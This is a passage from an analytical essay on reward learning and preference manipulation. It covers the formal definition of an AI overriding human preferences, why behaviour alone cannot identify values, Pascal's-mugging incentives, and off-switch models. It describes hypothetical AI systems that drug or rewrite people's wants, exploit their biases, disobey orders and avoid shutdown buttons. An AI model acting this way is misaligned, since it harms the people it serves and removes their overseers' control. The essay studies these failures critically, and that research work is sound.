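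Unchanged behaviour is evidence of insensitivity only if one knows that the person's wants have changed. An AI can't assume that drugging someone has changed their wants. The test is also about the planner, so it concerns what the person would do with reward functions they have never had.

### The addict who would stop for money

Heroin is the standard example of overriding, but real addicts don't behave like the forced planner. In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Caplan (2006) proposes a "gun-to-the-head test". If changing someone's incentives is enough to change their behaviour, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Threatening a paralysed man with a gun can't make him walk, but the same threat would stop most alcoholics from drinking. Caplan concludes that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol.

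This is nearly the same as the sensitivity test, because paying someone to skip a dose raises their reward for skipping it, which affects their choice in the same way as giving them a different reward function.

Much smaller incentives than a gun also work. *Choosing Money over Drugs* (Wesley, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that offered cocaine users either a 10-milligram dose or a sum of money. They chose the cocaine less often as the sum rose. For opioids, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 74 randomised trials that rewarded patients for abstaining from drugs or keeping to their treatment. In the trials that targeted illicit opioids, patients could earn about $10 a day on average. By the end of treatment, about 72% of patients with the incentive were doing better than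 the average patient without it. Larger payments were associated with larger effects across the trials. These patients were already taking a medication such as methadone, so their situation differs considerably from that of a person whom an AI has just injected, but their drug use clearly responded to the alternatives on offer.

On a strict reading of the sensitivity test, then, nobody has overridden these people. Scott (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, gives an example that counts heavily against this reading. A machine beams an urge into Caplan's head to slap himself in the face. He doesn't enjoy it or think it reasonable, and he loses his job and his friends over it. He would resist if someone threatened to shoot him, but in ordinary life he always gives in. The urge therefore counts as a preference under the gun-to-the-head test, even though it is clearly the result of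 outside interference.

Suppose that, in the feast example, the injection adds a pull of 0.8 towards heroin to whatever the person's reward function contains. The feast beats heroin by only 0.5, so they take the heroin, as the forced planner would, with the same regret of 1/2. A payment worth 0.4 for choosing the feast would raise its lead to 0.9, and they would choose the feast. Rewards in the paper run from −1 to 1, so a pull of more than 2 would beat every possible reward function, and the person would then be the forced planner. Sensitivity is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how much someone's wants would have to change before their choice changed.

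Regret gives the right answer about the slapping machine without any such refinement, provided that the urge isn't part of the reward function. If it is, taking the heroin is worth 0.8 to the injected person and the feast is worth 0.5, so they are choosing rationally under a twisted reward. Caplan and Scott are in effect arguing over which compatible pair describes an addict. Scott would leave the urge out of the reward, because he distinguishes goals, which people want to have, from urges, which they would rather be without. Caplan distrusts what addicts say about this, because expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame.

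Calling addiction compulsive also doesn't settle whether it would pass the sensitivity test. According to *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, some theories define compulsive drug use as a habit that is insensitive to its outcomes. Others attribute it to drug cues becoming more attractive, or to the user trying to escape a bad state of mind. In either of those cases, a better offer could still change what the user does.

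### No natural zero

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this definition has a defect, because an AI that doesn't help someone become perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences, though more mildly. Mara, who is noisily rational with β = 2, has soup on about 73% of days if nobody interferes, and her regret is 0.13 per lunch. The pizza drug raises it to 0.50, but the definition has no default from which to measure the increase, so the original 0.13 counts as overriding too.

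Armstrong at first found this acceptable. He reasoned that an AI that knew what people wanted but let them flounder would hardly be a success. When he restated the idea, he treated it as a problem. He could see no clear way to separate telling an AI not to force people to act against their rewards from telling it to make sure they maximise those rewards. He compared this with telling an AI to reduce suffering, hoping it will cure diseases, and finding that it tries to rid the universe of every unpleasant emotion.

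The paper's formula measures regret against the best action available to the AI, so, oddly, doing nothing can become an override when the AI gains a new ability. If the AI can only drug Mara or leave her alone, leaving her alone is its best action and has no regret. If it can also operate on her brain so that she always picks soup, leaving her alone has a regret of 0.13 and therefore counts as an override.

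An obvious fix is to count only the regret the AI adds. The drug would then score 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37, and leaving Mara alone would score 0 by definition. This is an improvement for a system that orders lunch, because it is clear what leaving her alone means. It is less clear for a system that has to arrange the menu, because every arrangement affects what she picks. The fix also doesn't solve the problem of the brain surgery, which would score −0.13, better than leaving her alone.

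### What regret leaves out

The surgery illustrates what Armstrong and Mindermann call the main problem with their formalism: it doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. In their construction, the AI can set R^a equal to the person's own R. It then uses Mara's own standard of what is good for her and alters her brain so that she always achieves it. Both formulas assign this zero regret.

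*Rationalising humans* accepts that this would be fine if R captured everything the person cared about. But many people value their own identity and freedom from coercion, and it's hard to see how to put these into a reward function. *Preferences over non rewards* adds that people judge a situation partly by how they got into it, and resent it much more if someone forced or manipulated them into it.

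The formalism can represent part of this, because the states already record whether the AI has intervened, and a reward function could subtract something from every state marked 1. The paper rules this out by assuming that R doesn't depend on the mark, which means assuming that people don't mind the intervention itself. Suppose instead that Mara does mind, and that this lowers her reward by 0.2 per lunch. She then gets 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 after the surgery and 0.37 if the AI leaves her alone, so under the paper's formula the AI should no longer operate.

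The branch formula is built to ignore any difference that shifts every value on a branch equally, so that arbitrary constants can't affect the result. A person's dislike of having been operated on is such a difference, so the formula ignores that too. The paper's formula can include the objection, but someone has to supply the 0.2, and nothing Mara does after the operation would reveal it. The evidence would have to come from how hard she would have tried to prevent the operation.

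Even a correct entry for coercion might not be enough. A commenter on *Rationalising humans* agrees that an AI wouldn't turn people into highly competent zombies if it really understood that they didn't want this. But the AI would still search its model of their preferences for whatever scores best, including any loopholes, and the designer could only hope that it didn't find one.

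## Why behaviour alone cannot show that someone was overridden

*Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* mentions in passing the possibility that people are really opioid maximisers who become irrational whenever nobody injects them. In the feast example, suppose the person's own reward function is pleasure, so heroin scores 1 and the feast 1/3. Their planner is rational after an injection, but without one it chooses the feast whatever the reward function is. This planner and reward function together predict exactly what the person does. The person now has no regret after an injection, because they take the best option available, but without one they lose 2/3 by choosing the feast. On this account, an AI that withholds the injection is overriding their preferences.

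Nobody believes this, but nothing the person does is evidence against it. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the same point with an agent whose whole program fits in one sentence. The agent starts by pressing button 0 and switches between button 0 and button 1 each time an outsider presses a button called X. Perhaps the agent values button 0, and X works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values button 1, and X works like release from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys. The program is the same in all three cases, so studying it won't show which one is right.

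### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the general result that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function, just as the earlier planner always returned "have soup". Observing behaviour can therefore rule out planners that could never produce it, but it can't rule out any reward functions.

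Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Some make no difference to what is best for the person, and others disappear if the AI watches a rational person in enough different environments. This one remains even when the AI knows the whole policy. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, the AI has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

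P(p) is the probability of each planner before any observation, and behaviour doesn't supply it. The researchers compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

They also use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how much regret this ignorance can lead to. Whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. Suppose Mara's reward for each dish could be anything from −1 to 1. Ordering the wrong dish could then give her 2 less reward than ordering the right one. An AI that always orders soup risks the full loss of 2, while one that tosses a coin risks an average loss of 1, and no strategy has a better worst case than that.

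### Why simplicity does not help

The opioid story looks contrived, but preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule it out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless.

Take Mara and the pizza drug again. The sensible explanation is that she prefers soup by 0.5 and that the drug forces her to order pizza. The paper constructs three *degenerate pairs* that fit equally well:

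- (p_π, 0): Mara wants nothing at all, and her planner returns her actual behaviour for any reward function.
- (p_g, R_π): Mara gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. Her planner is greedy, which means it takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): Mara gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

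All three are about as short as the policy itself. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so adding a short instruction to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. Adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "return this for every reward function", gives a degenerate pair. Suppose the shortest program for Mara's policy is a million bits long and the extra instructions never take more than 300 bits. The program for any compatible pair is then at least 999,700 bits long, and the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,300. The sensible pair could be at most 600 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

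If a planner p and a reward function R produce Mara's behaviour, so does their *negated pair*, −p and −R. Here −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), and the two minus signs cancel. Every explanation of a person's behaviour therefore has an equally simple alternative in which the person wants the exact opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

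The table gives the regret per lunch under each pair.

| Pair | What Mara wants | Regret if drugged | Regret if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, (p_f, R) | Soup | 0.5 | 0 |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| (p_g, R_π) | Whatever she does | 0 | 0 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anything but what she does | 1 | 1 |
| Negated sensible, (−p_f, −R) | To avoid soup | 0 | 0.5 |

Under every degenerate pair, the drug makes no difference to regret, so an AI that settled on one of them could not tell that drugging Mara had made things worse for her. Under the negated pair, the two minus signs make leaving her alone count as the override. This is the same kind of reversal as in the opioid story.

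Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. One could penalise explanations that take a long time to compute, but (p_π, 0) runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair looks slower because the planner has to check the reward of every action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can extract the policy and run it directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Some people have suggested requiring the two parts to be about equally complex. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that one could use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest, which can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

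### How much of this has a proof

The proof that all these pairs fit the behaviour is complete, but the results about their length hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single 0, so that simplicity would favour it, but they would have to know the sensible pair already.

The claim that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. One is that a sensible pair has to specify how large each human bias is in every situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each offer was due to bias.

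The better argument is that people who agree about the behaviour can still disagree about what was rational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two people can know the same policy and divide it differently into wants and mistakes, the division must contain information that the policy doesn't. The researchers also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, though they acknowledge that this is weaker evidence.

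The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the sensible pair turned out to be as simple as the degenerate ones, it would only tie with them and with its own negation.

One objection is that, by the same reasoning, simplicity couldn't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, yet physicists do separate them. A "law" that outputs the whole history of the universe whatever the starting point is no more complex than the real laws and conditions together. The objection has some force, because the shortest program for Mara's policy may well contain one part that resembles her wants and another that resembles her planning. A degenerate pair uses that program whole, without distinguishing the parts. But labelling the parts goes beyond choosing the shortest pair, because it requires a rule for recognising a want.

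### What she says she regrets

A *normative assumption* favours one compatible pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. No observation can confirm it, so it is part of the definition of what a person wants. People clearly make such assumptions, since nearly everyone regards anchoring as a mistake rather than a value. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. An AI can't learn human values from unlabelled behaviour alone, and programmers may supply some labels without noticing, such as by correcting "obvious" errors.

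One possible normative assumption is that people's expressions of regret, in the everyday sense, reveal their preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides Mara's lunch, and she says she is glad when she gets soup and sorry when she gets pizza. Without a normative assumption, these remarks are just more behaviour, and she might simply enjoy making them. If the designer assumes that they reveal her preferences, the system can conclude that she prefers soup. She might still want soup, try to lie about it, and botch the lie. But if she also goes out of her way to get soup every day, that explanation would require her to botch that too. Favouring simpler explanations helps here because the assumption about regret has already ruled out so many alternatives.

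The assumption needs exceptions even in ordinary life, because people thank relatives for presents they don't like. An AI could also easily make it fail. A drug that changes what Mara orders could also change what she says, and she might sincerely say that she regrets having ordered soup for years. An AI that took such statements at face value would count them as evidence that the drug had helped her.

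Counting only what she said before the AI intervened gives the right answer in the drug case, but the wrong one if the intervention freed someone from a life they would later have regretted. Treating the two cases differently requires a further assumption about which changes to a person's preferences are legitimate.

### What other people think of her choices

Mara's friends haven't taken the drug, so they can still say that she has always liked soup and that something is wrong. When an override is isolated, other people's judgements are therefore better evidence about it than the person's own statements, which the intervention can change.

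Other people's judgments are less useful against an AI that influences everyone at once. Propaganda that changes what a whole town wants may also change what its residents regard as a mistake. Friends can also miss a change that is slow or looks like growing up. And since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, the AI's conclusion would depend partly on whom it asked.

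### How she reaches her decision

Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate a third source of evidence with a poker game. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and must decide whether to call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may want to seduce Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet her decision to call fits both. She may be relying on the odds to win the money, or on Bob's confidence, which suggests that she will lose to him.

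Her decision procedure could show whether she wants the money or Bob. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob.

This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled. In the comments on one of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless one also had a function that turned the model into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would be another normative assumption.

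How much evidence from the brain can show depends on what the intervention changed. Suppose the pizza drug leaves the part of Mara's brain that ranks meals untouched and takes over the part that places the order. An observer who could read both parts would find that she still ranked soup first. Even if she said otherwise, that would be strong evidence of an override. But an AI could instead rewrite the ranking itself, and her brain would then look like that of someone who had always preferred pizza. Comparing it with a scan from before the operation would reveal the change, which her lunches and statements couldn't reliably do. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the AI had overridden her or released her, just as knowing the whole program of the agent with the X button doesn't show what it values.

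### The danger of learning mistakes first

A designer might therefore first teach an AI about human irrationality and then let it work out people's values from their behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this order is dangerous, because an AI that knows people's weaknesses can exploit those weaknesses before it knows what people want.

They simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000, and whose goal is to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Write Δ_R for the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p for the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user watches to the end with probability

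exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

but watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, so the tricks bring them nothing. Doing something else is worth 0.

Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but gave them a reward of about +3. One other system started out knowing only the preferences, and another only the weaknesses. These two were equally good at getting users to watch, but the one that knew the weaknesses harmed users more at first. As each learned the rest from what users watched, the users' reward under both systems drifted towards −2.4.

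The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Systems that knew users' preferences first did less harm, but only for a while, and every system that aimed for completed views left users worse off than if those users had done something else. The goal of giving users what they wanted protected them in the long run. The size of the harm also depends on the arbitrary constant 10, since a larger one would make mediocre videos worth watching. Still, the simulation shows why high engagement is poor evidence that a system is serving people, and why a designer shouldn't release an AI that has learned people's biases but not yet their values.

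### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

The impossibility theorem assumes that the AI knows nothing about the planner. Designers usually know something, so it is more practical to ask how much harm a slightly wrong model of the planner does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for the standard models.

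Their most encouraging result is that a system that assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward function with the right best policies, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential rule. If Mara has soup on 60% of days for some complicated reason, the system still learns to order soup. But it is only sure to rank all policies correctly if any error in its model is limited to β. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error.

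The inferred reward function can also be badly wrong if the system is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how the environment responds to their actions. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, the error can reach about 0.5. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how common they are. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can mislead the system, but they note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, and such people are probably rare.

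The encouraging result doesn't extend to overriding, so a system that tolerates ordinary mistakes can still misread an imposed craving. The result requires the best action to be the most frequent one, but a drugged Mara orders pizza every day. It also fails without a drug if Mara gives in to the pizza counter seven days out of ten.

More recent work has the same limit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their real one, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward function then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The paper measures how well the person does by their regret, so the guarantee is useful when that regret is small. If Mara loses 0.5 at every lunch because of the drug, a system that does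 as well as she does isn't much help. The paper's assumption also doesn't hold for her, because her craving doesn't fit a reward function close to her real one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a system with a wrong model still arrives at a well-defined reward function, but that function need not be the person's own. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from watching people in sufficiently different environments can carry over to new environments. That removes an ambiguity about rewards, but someone still has to supply the right planner.

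Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a planner by hand. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, they train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one. In one test with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrations only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. A second arm trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82% of the distance to the goal, against 90% with the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. The system also did well when the demonstrations reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to work backwards from. Reward labels can therefore rule out a negated pair, because they show the direction of the demonstrator's mistakes.

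In the main experiments, the system learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. The labels came from a simulator that already contained the true rewards. The method also requires people to behave the same way in use as they did in training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes also assumes that their policy stays fixed over time. An AI that drugs someone breaks both assumptions, unless the training examples already include people on that drug. Somebody would then have to label those examples with what the drugged people really wanted, and an opioid maximiser's label would differ from everyone else's.

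## When a reward learner would gain by overriding people

Suppose somebody does supply good labels, and an AI correctly becomes almost certain that Mara has an ordinary reward function R and that any policy it imposes on her is forced. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this AI could still gain by changing her. One argument relies on the AI's remaining doubt about what she wants, and the other on her mistakes.

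### A small chance of a large reward

A careful AI doesn't rule anything out completely, so it gives a small probability, ε, to the twisted reward, under which Mara really wants whatever the AI has made her pursue. It gives the remaining 1 − ε to R. The AI can leave her alone, or pick a reward function R^a and impose the policy that is best under R^a.

Assume for now that Mara is perfectly rational if left alone. The twisted reward and R agree on that branch, so leaving her alone is worth V*(R) whichever of them is true. If the AI imposes the policy, it gets V*(R^a) if the twisted reward is true. If R is true, it gets whatever the imposed policy happens to be worth by the standard of R, written V(R | π^a). Imposing the policy is therefore worth

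ε × V*(R^a) + (1 − ε) × V(R | π^a)

and overriding pays if this is more than V*(R). Although ε is small, the AI gets to choose R^a, so it can look for one with a very large V*(R^a).

Suppose Mara's life is worth 100 by her own standard, ε is one in a million, and the AI can make her want something on which she would score a billion. Even if her new life is worth nothing by R, imposing it has an expected value of 1,000, so the AI overrides her while being 99.9999% sure that this ruins her life.

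*Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (Armstrong, 2017) describes this case with an AI that can perform brain surgery. The AI operates if, roughly, Ωε > V*(R), where Ω is the highest value that any allowed reward function could reach after the surgery. The title refers to a thought experiment about people who maximise expected value and so give in to wildly improbable promises. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the promised reward can be finite, unlike in Pascal's wager about God, as long as it grows faster than its probability shrinks.

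One commenter couldn't see where the reward became large enough to count as a mugging, since a human can actually carry out the imposed policy. Armstrong replied by comparing a full human reward function with one whose only content is "the human doesn't eat". Someone rebuilt to want only that can satisfy it completely, while nobody gets everything that people ordinarily want. Unlike the argument about a billion, this one needs only a goal that is easier to achieve.

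It also works when rewards have an upper limit, as they do in the 2018 paper. Put everything on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and suppose that the best life open to Mara scores 0.3. The AI can give her a goal that she can achieve in full, so V*(R^a) = 1. Let δ be what the imposed policy costs her by the standard of R. Overriding pays if

ε + (1 − ε)(0.3 − δ) > 0.3

which rearranges to

δ < 0.7ε / (1 − ε)

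| AI's probability for the twisted reward, ε | Largest loss worth imposing, δ | Share of what Mara has |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% |

With ε = 0.01, the AI would impose a policy on Mara only if it preserved nearly 98% of what her life is worth to her. So if the AI's doubt is small, limiting rewards prevents the disaster and leaves only small losses. People whose wishes are hard to satisfy are most at risk. If Mara's best life scored 0.9, the largest loss the AI would impose at the same ε would be 0.001.

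### Making people rational

The other argument doesn't depend on improbable reward functions. It concerns the brain surgery described earlier, in which the AI sets R^a = R so that the noisily rational Mara always picks soup. The twisted reward is then the same as R on both branches, and ε drops out of the formula:

ε × V*(R) + (1 − ε) × V*(R) = V*(R) = 0.50

Leaving her alone is worth 0.37, so the AI gains 0.13 per lunch by operating on her. *Rationalising humans* concludes that an AI of this kind will always turn an imperfectly rational person into a perfect maximiser if it can.

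Learning more about Mara weakens the mugging, because the gain shrinks as ε falls, but it doesn't weaken this argument, which applies even to an AI that knows R for certain. A rule against overriding wouldn't help either if it used the regret definition, because that definition also counts Mara's everyday mistakes as overriding.

An AI could also combine the two. It might make Mara reliable about soup and, at the same time, give her a passion for something easy to supply, such as blue trays. *Rationalising humans* predicts a compromise like this in practice, with an R^a that is very easy to satisfy and gives up little reward as measured by R.

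### What the AI is able to do

In both arguments, the AI has unlimited power to rewrite people and no other way to help them. An AI that could order soup for Mara would get the full 0.50 that way, and brain surgery would add nothing. The rationalising argument applies best to things people have to do for themselves, such as practising the piano or keeping up a friendship.

Suppose that in the mugging, rewards have a maximum of 1 and the AI can choose any R^a. It can choose one that gives Mara 1 whenever she does what is best under R, and 0 otherwise. She still acts optimally under R, so δ is 0, and the twisted reward still reaches its maximum. No other R^a scores higher, and any that scores as high must also leave R fully satisfied. The AI has a reason to operate on Mara, but the operation causes no regret, so it doesn't count as overriding under Definition 11.

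The harm comes from an AI with cruder tools. If it can only create a craving for pizza, it has to choose between creating that craving and leaving Mara alone, and it will accept losses like those in the table. This isn't very comforting, because drugs, adverts and propaganda are all crude in this way.

### Putting reward functions on one scale

The harmless operation also shows that the AI's gain can come entirely from a change of scale. Mara, if rational, behaves the same way before and after it, but the AI scores the same life at 0.3 under one reward function and 1 under the other. As in the heroin model, her behavior gives no basis for comparing the two numbers.

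The same problem affects people who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes someone choosing between creating one person and creating a thousand. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, can decide the choice even if they think it is very unlikely to be true, because its numbers are larger than average utilitarianism's.

Armstrong tentatively suggests normalising the reward functions to remedy the mugging, perhaps by dividing each by its own V* so that its best possible score is 1. In the example with a billion, the AI divides the twisted reward by a billion and R by 100. Overriding Mara can then gain at most 1 with a probability of one in a million, so the AI would accept a loss of only about a millionth of what she has. In the example with a maximum of 1, the largest acceptable loss at ε = 0.01 falls from 2.4% to 0.7% of what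 she has.

Normalising each branch separately would go further, because the best life on each branch would score 1 and the AI would never gain by changing a rational person. But the AI would also fail to notice when an intervention, such as curing an illness, made a better life possible.

Armstrong doubted that dividing by V* would always work, because the AI would have to do it once, at the start. Suppose it divides the twisted reward by 1, the most it knows how to achieve at that point, and later discovers a way to achieve 1,000. With ε = 0.01, overriding Mara is now worth about 10 and leaving her alone about 1, so the AI again gains by overriding her. Recalculating the divisor would prevent this, but the AI would then rank the same outcomes differently at different times and might undo its earlier plans. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises the same problem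 about someone who normalises moral theories before learning the size of the universe.

That post proposes a more elaborate scale. It uses a hypothetical lottery in which the AI draws one of its candidate reward functions at random, according to their probabilities, and does whatever is best for that one. The AI then divides each function by the gap between its highest achievable value and its expected value under this lottery. If the only options are to leave Mara alone or to impose one particular policy, the sizes of the rewards cancel out and only the probabilities matter. With R at 99% and the twisted reward at 1%, the probability-weighted gain from leaving her alone is 99², or about 9,800, times the gain from overriding her, even if the twisted reward for overriding her is a billion.

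The squaring may also be a flaw. Armstrong calls it double counting, because a probable reward function gains weight twice. The squaring protects Mara if the AI is right about her, but if an AI were 99% sure of R(++, −) in the heroin model, this scale would make it favour forced heroin just as strongly.

*intertheoretic utility comparison examples* tests five ways of putting utility functions on a common scale against four requirements, such as ignoring duplicate options. Only the crudest, which sets each function's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0, meets them all. However, the theory behind these comparisons, as *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* states it, assumes that the agent never sees evidence that changes its values, and a reward learner sees such evidence all the time.

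Normalisation can't block the rationalising argument, because that argument involves only one reward function. However R is normalised, Mara scores higher on it by always picking soup than by picking it 73% of the time.

### A wish not to be coerced

So far Mara hasn't minded the operation itself. If she does mind, her objection counts as part of δ, and a small objection can stop the mugging when rewards have a maximum. In the example with ε = 0.01, an objection worth more than 0.007 is enough. Stopping the rationalising argument takes a larger objection, worth more than 0.13 per lunch.

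Such an objection protects Mara only if the AI represents it correctly, so the commenter on *Rationalising humans* had good reason to worry about loopholes. Suppose the AI knows 1,000 coercive ways to make Mara pick soup every day, and its model classifies 990 of them as coercion. It subtracts 0.2 from the score of each of those and nothing from the other ten. Because the AI picks the method with the highest score, it will choose one of the ten. A model that is right about 99% of methods therefore gives her no protection. Even if the model had only a one-in-1,000 chance of missing each method, and the misses were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that it missed at least one.

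A designer might instead require the AI to get Mara's consent. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, considers an AI that knows an operation would help someone but can't perform it unless they agree, so it would try to persuade them. The AI calculates that Mara's agreement is worth 0.13 per lunch, which gives it a reason to choose the wording and timing most likely to make her say yes. The designer would have to define which methods of persuasion are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent, which Armstrong calls the fundamental problem. He adds that forcing and arguing might be almost the same thing to a sufficiently powerful AI.

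### Robots that disobey

Mindermann and Armstrong describe the rationalising argument as the darker side of an argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. The robot doesn't know the person's reward function but learns about it from the orders.

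Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot sometimes disobeys anyone who isn't perfectly rational. Its expected reward is never lower than that of an obedient robot. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

After Mara had soup at seven lunches and pizza at three, the system was about 98% sure that she preferred soup by 0.5. An order for pizza now would lower that to about 95%. If the dish she likes less is worth 0, bringing her soup anyway has an expected value of 0.48 and bringing the pizza has one of 0.02, so a robot that relied on its model would bring the soup.

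This is annoying for Mara, but the robot hasn't changed her. She can complain, and she can order pizza again tomorrow. In the simplified game that Milli and colleagues analyse, nothing the robot does affects later rounds, so it can't change how people give orders. It also doesn't need to, because it carries out the actions itself and can get the best result by ignoring bad orders. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person would take control away from them. That conclusion requires a robot that can alter people and can't do everything on their behalf.

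Milli and colleagues are also cautious about disobedience in practice, because the robot's model of people will be wrong. In their simulations, a robot whose model leaves out something people care about disobeys too often, and can do worse than a robot that obeys blindly. For example, Mara may have ordered pizza because the soup has been too salty all week, but the robot's model doesn't include salt. Adding irrelevant features to the model does much less harm, since it makes the robot more obedient. They suggest that a robot obey for an initial period (ten orders in their test), check whether its model can explain those orders, and stay obedient if it can't.

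Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that this check catches only some errors. A robot that can't distinguish two actions might predict every order perfectly, pass the check, and then always carry out the worse of the two. The guarantee that disobedience does no harm on average also assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from what it sees. In one of Carey's examples, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot causes a loss of 50 whatever the person orders, even if told to shut down. The person can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so on average they would be better off without the robot. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown button fixes this example, but not a variant in which the robot can avoid situations where the button works.

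Later replies concern the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot that is unsure what a rational person wants does best by letting them switch it off. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user, Alice, would like a certain hotel. The expected value is 40 if it books without asking and 40.5 if it asks first. Asking is no longer better if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants. People misstate their preferences more often than that, so an assistant this confident would book the hotel without asking her.

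Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people whose rationality is limited and find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. This is a problem because the arguments about overriding begin with an AI that has almost no uncertainty left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, makes a related objection under the name "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which had hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would keep AI safe.

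An AI may even have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person if it knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can see which version of an operating system some code was written for, while only the user knows which version the computer runs. Code for the newer version can crash the older one, but running older code on the newer version does little damage. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair can expect a payoff of 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, they can expect 1.75. Giving the person more information is not a reliable remedy, because it sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

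All of these models hold the person's preferences fixed. Neth points out that the standard argument for asking before acting assumes that asking won't change what Alice wants, and mentions that an AI might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Letting people switch the AI off wouldn't remove that incentive, because an AI could slip Mara the pizza drug and then obey every order she gave.

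## Reward learning that the AI cannot steer, and what it misses

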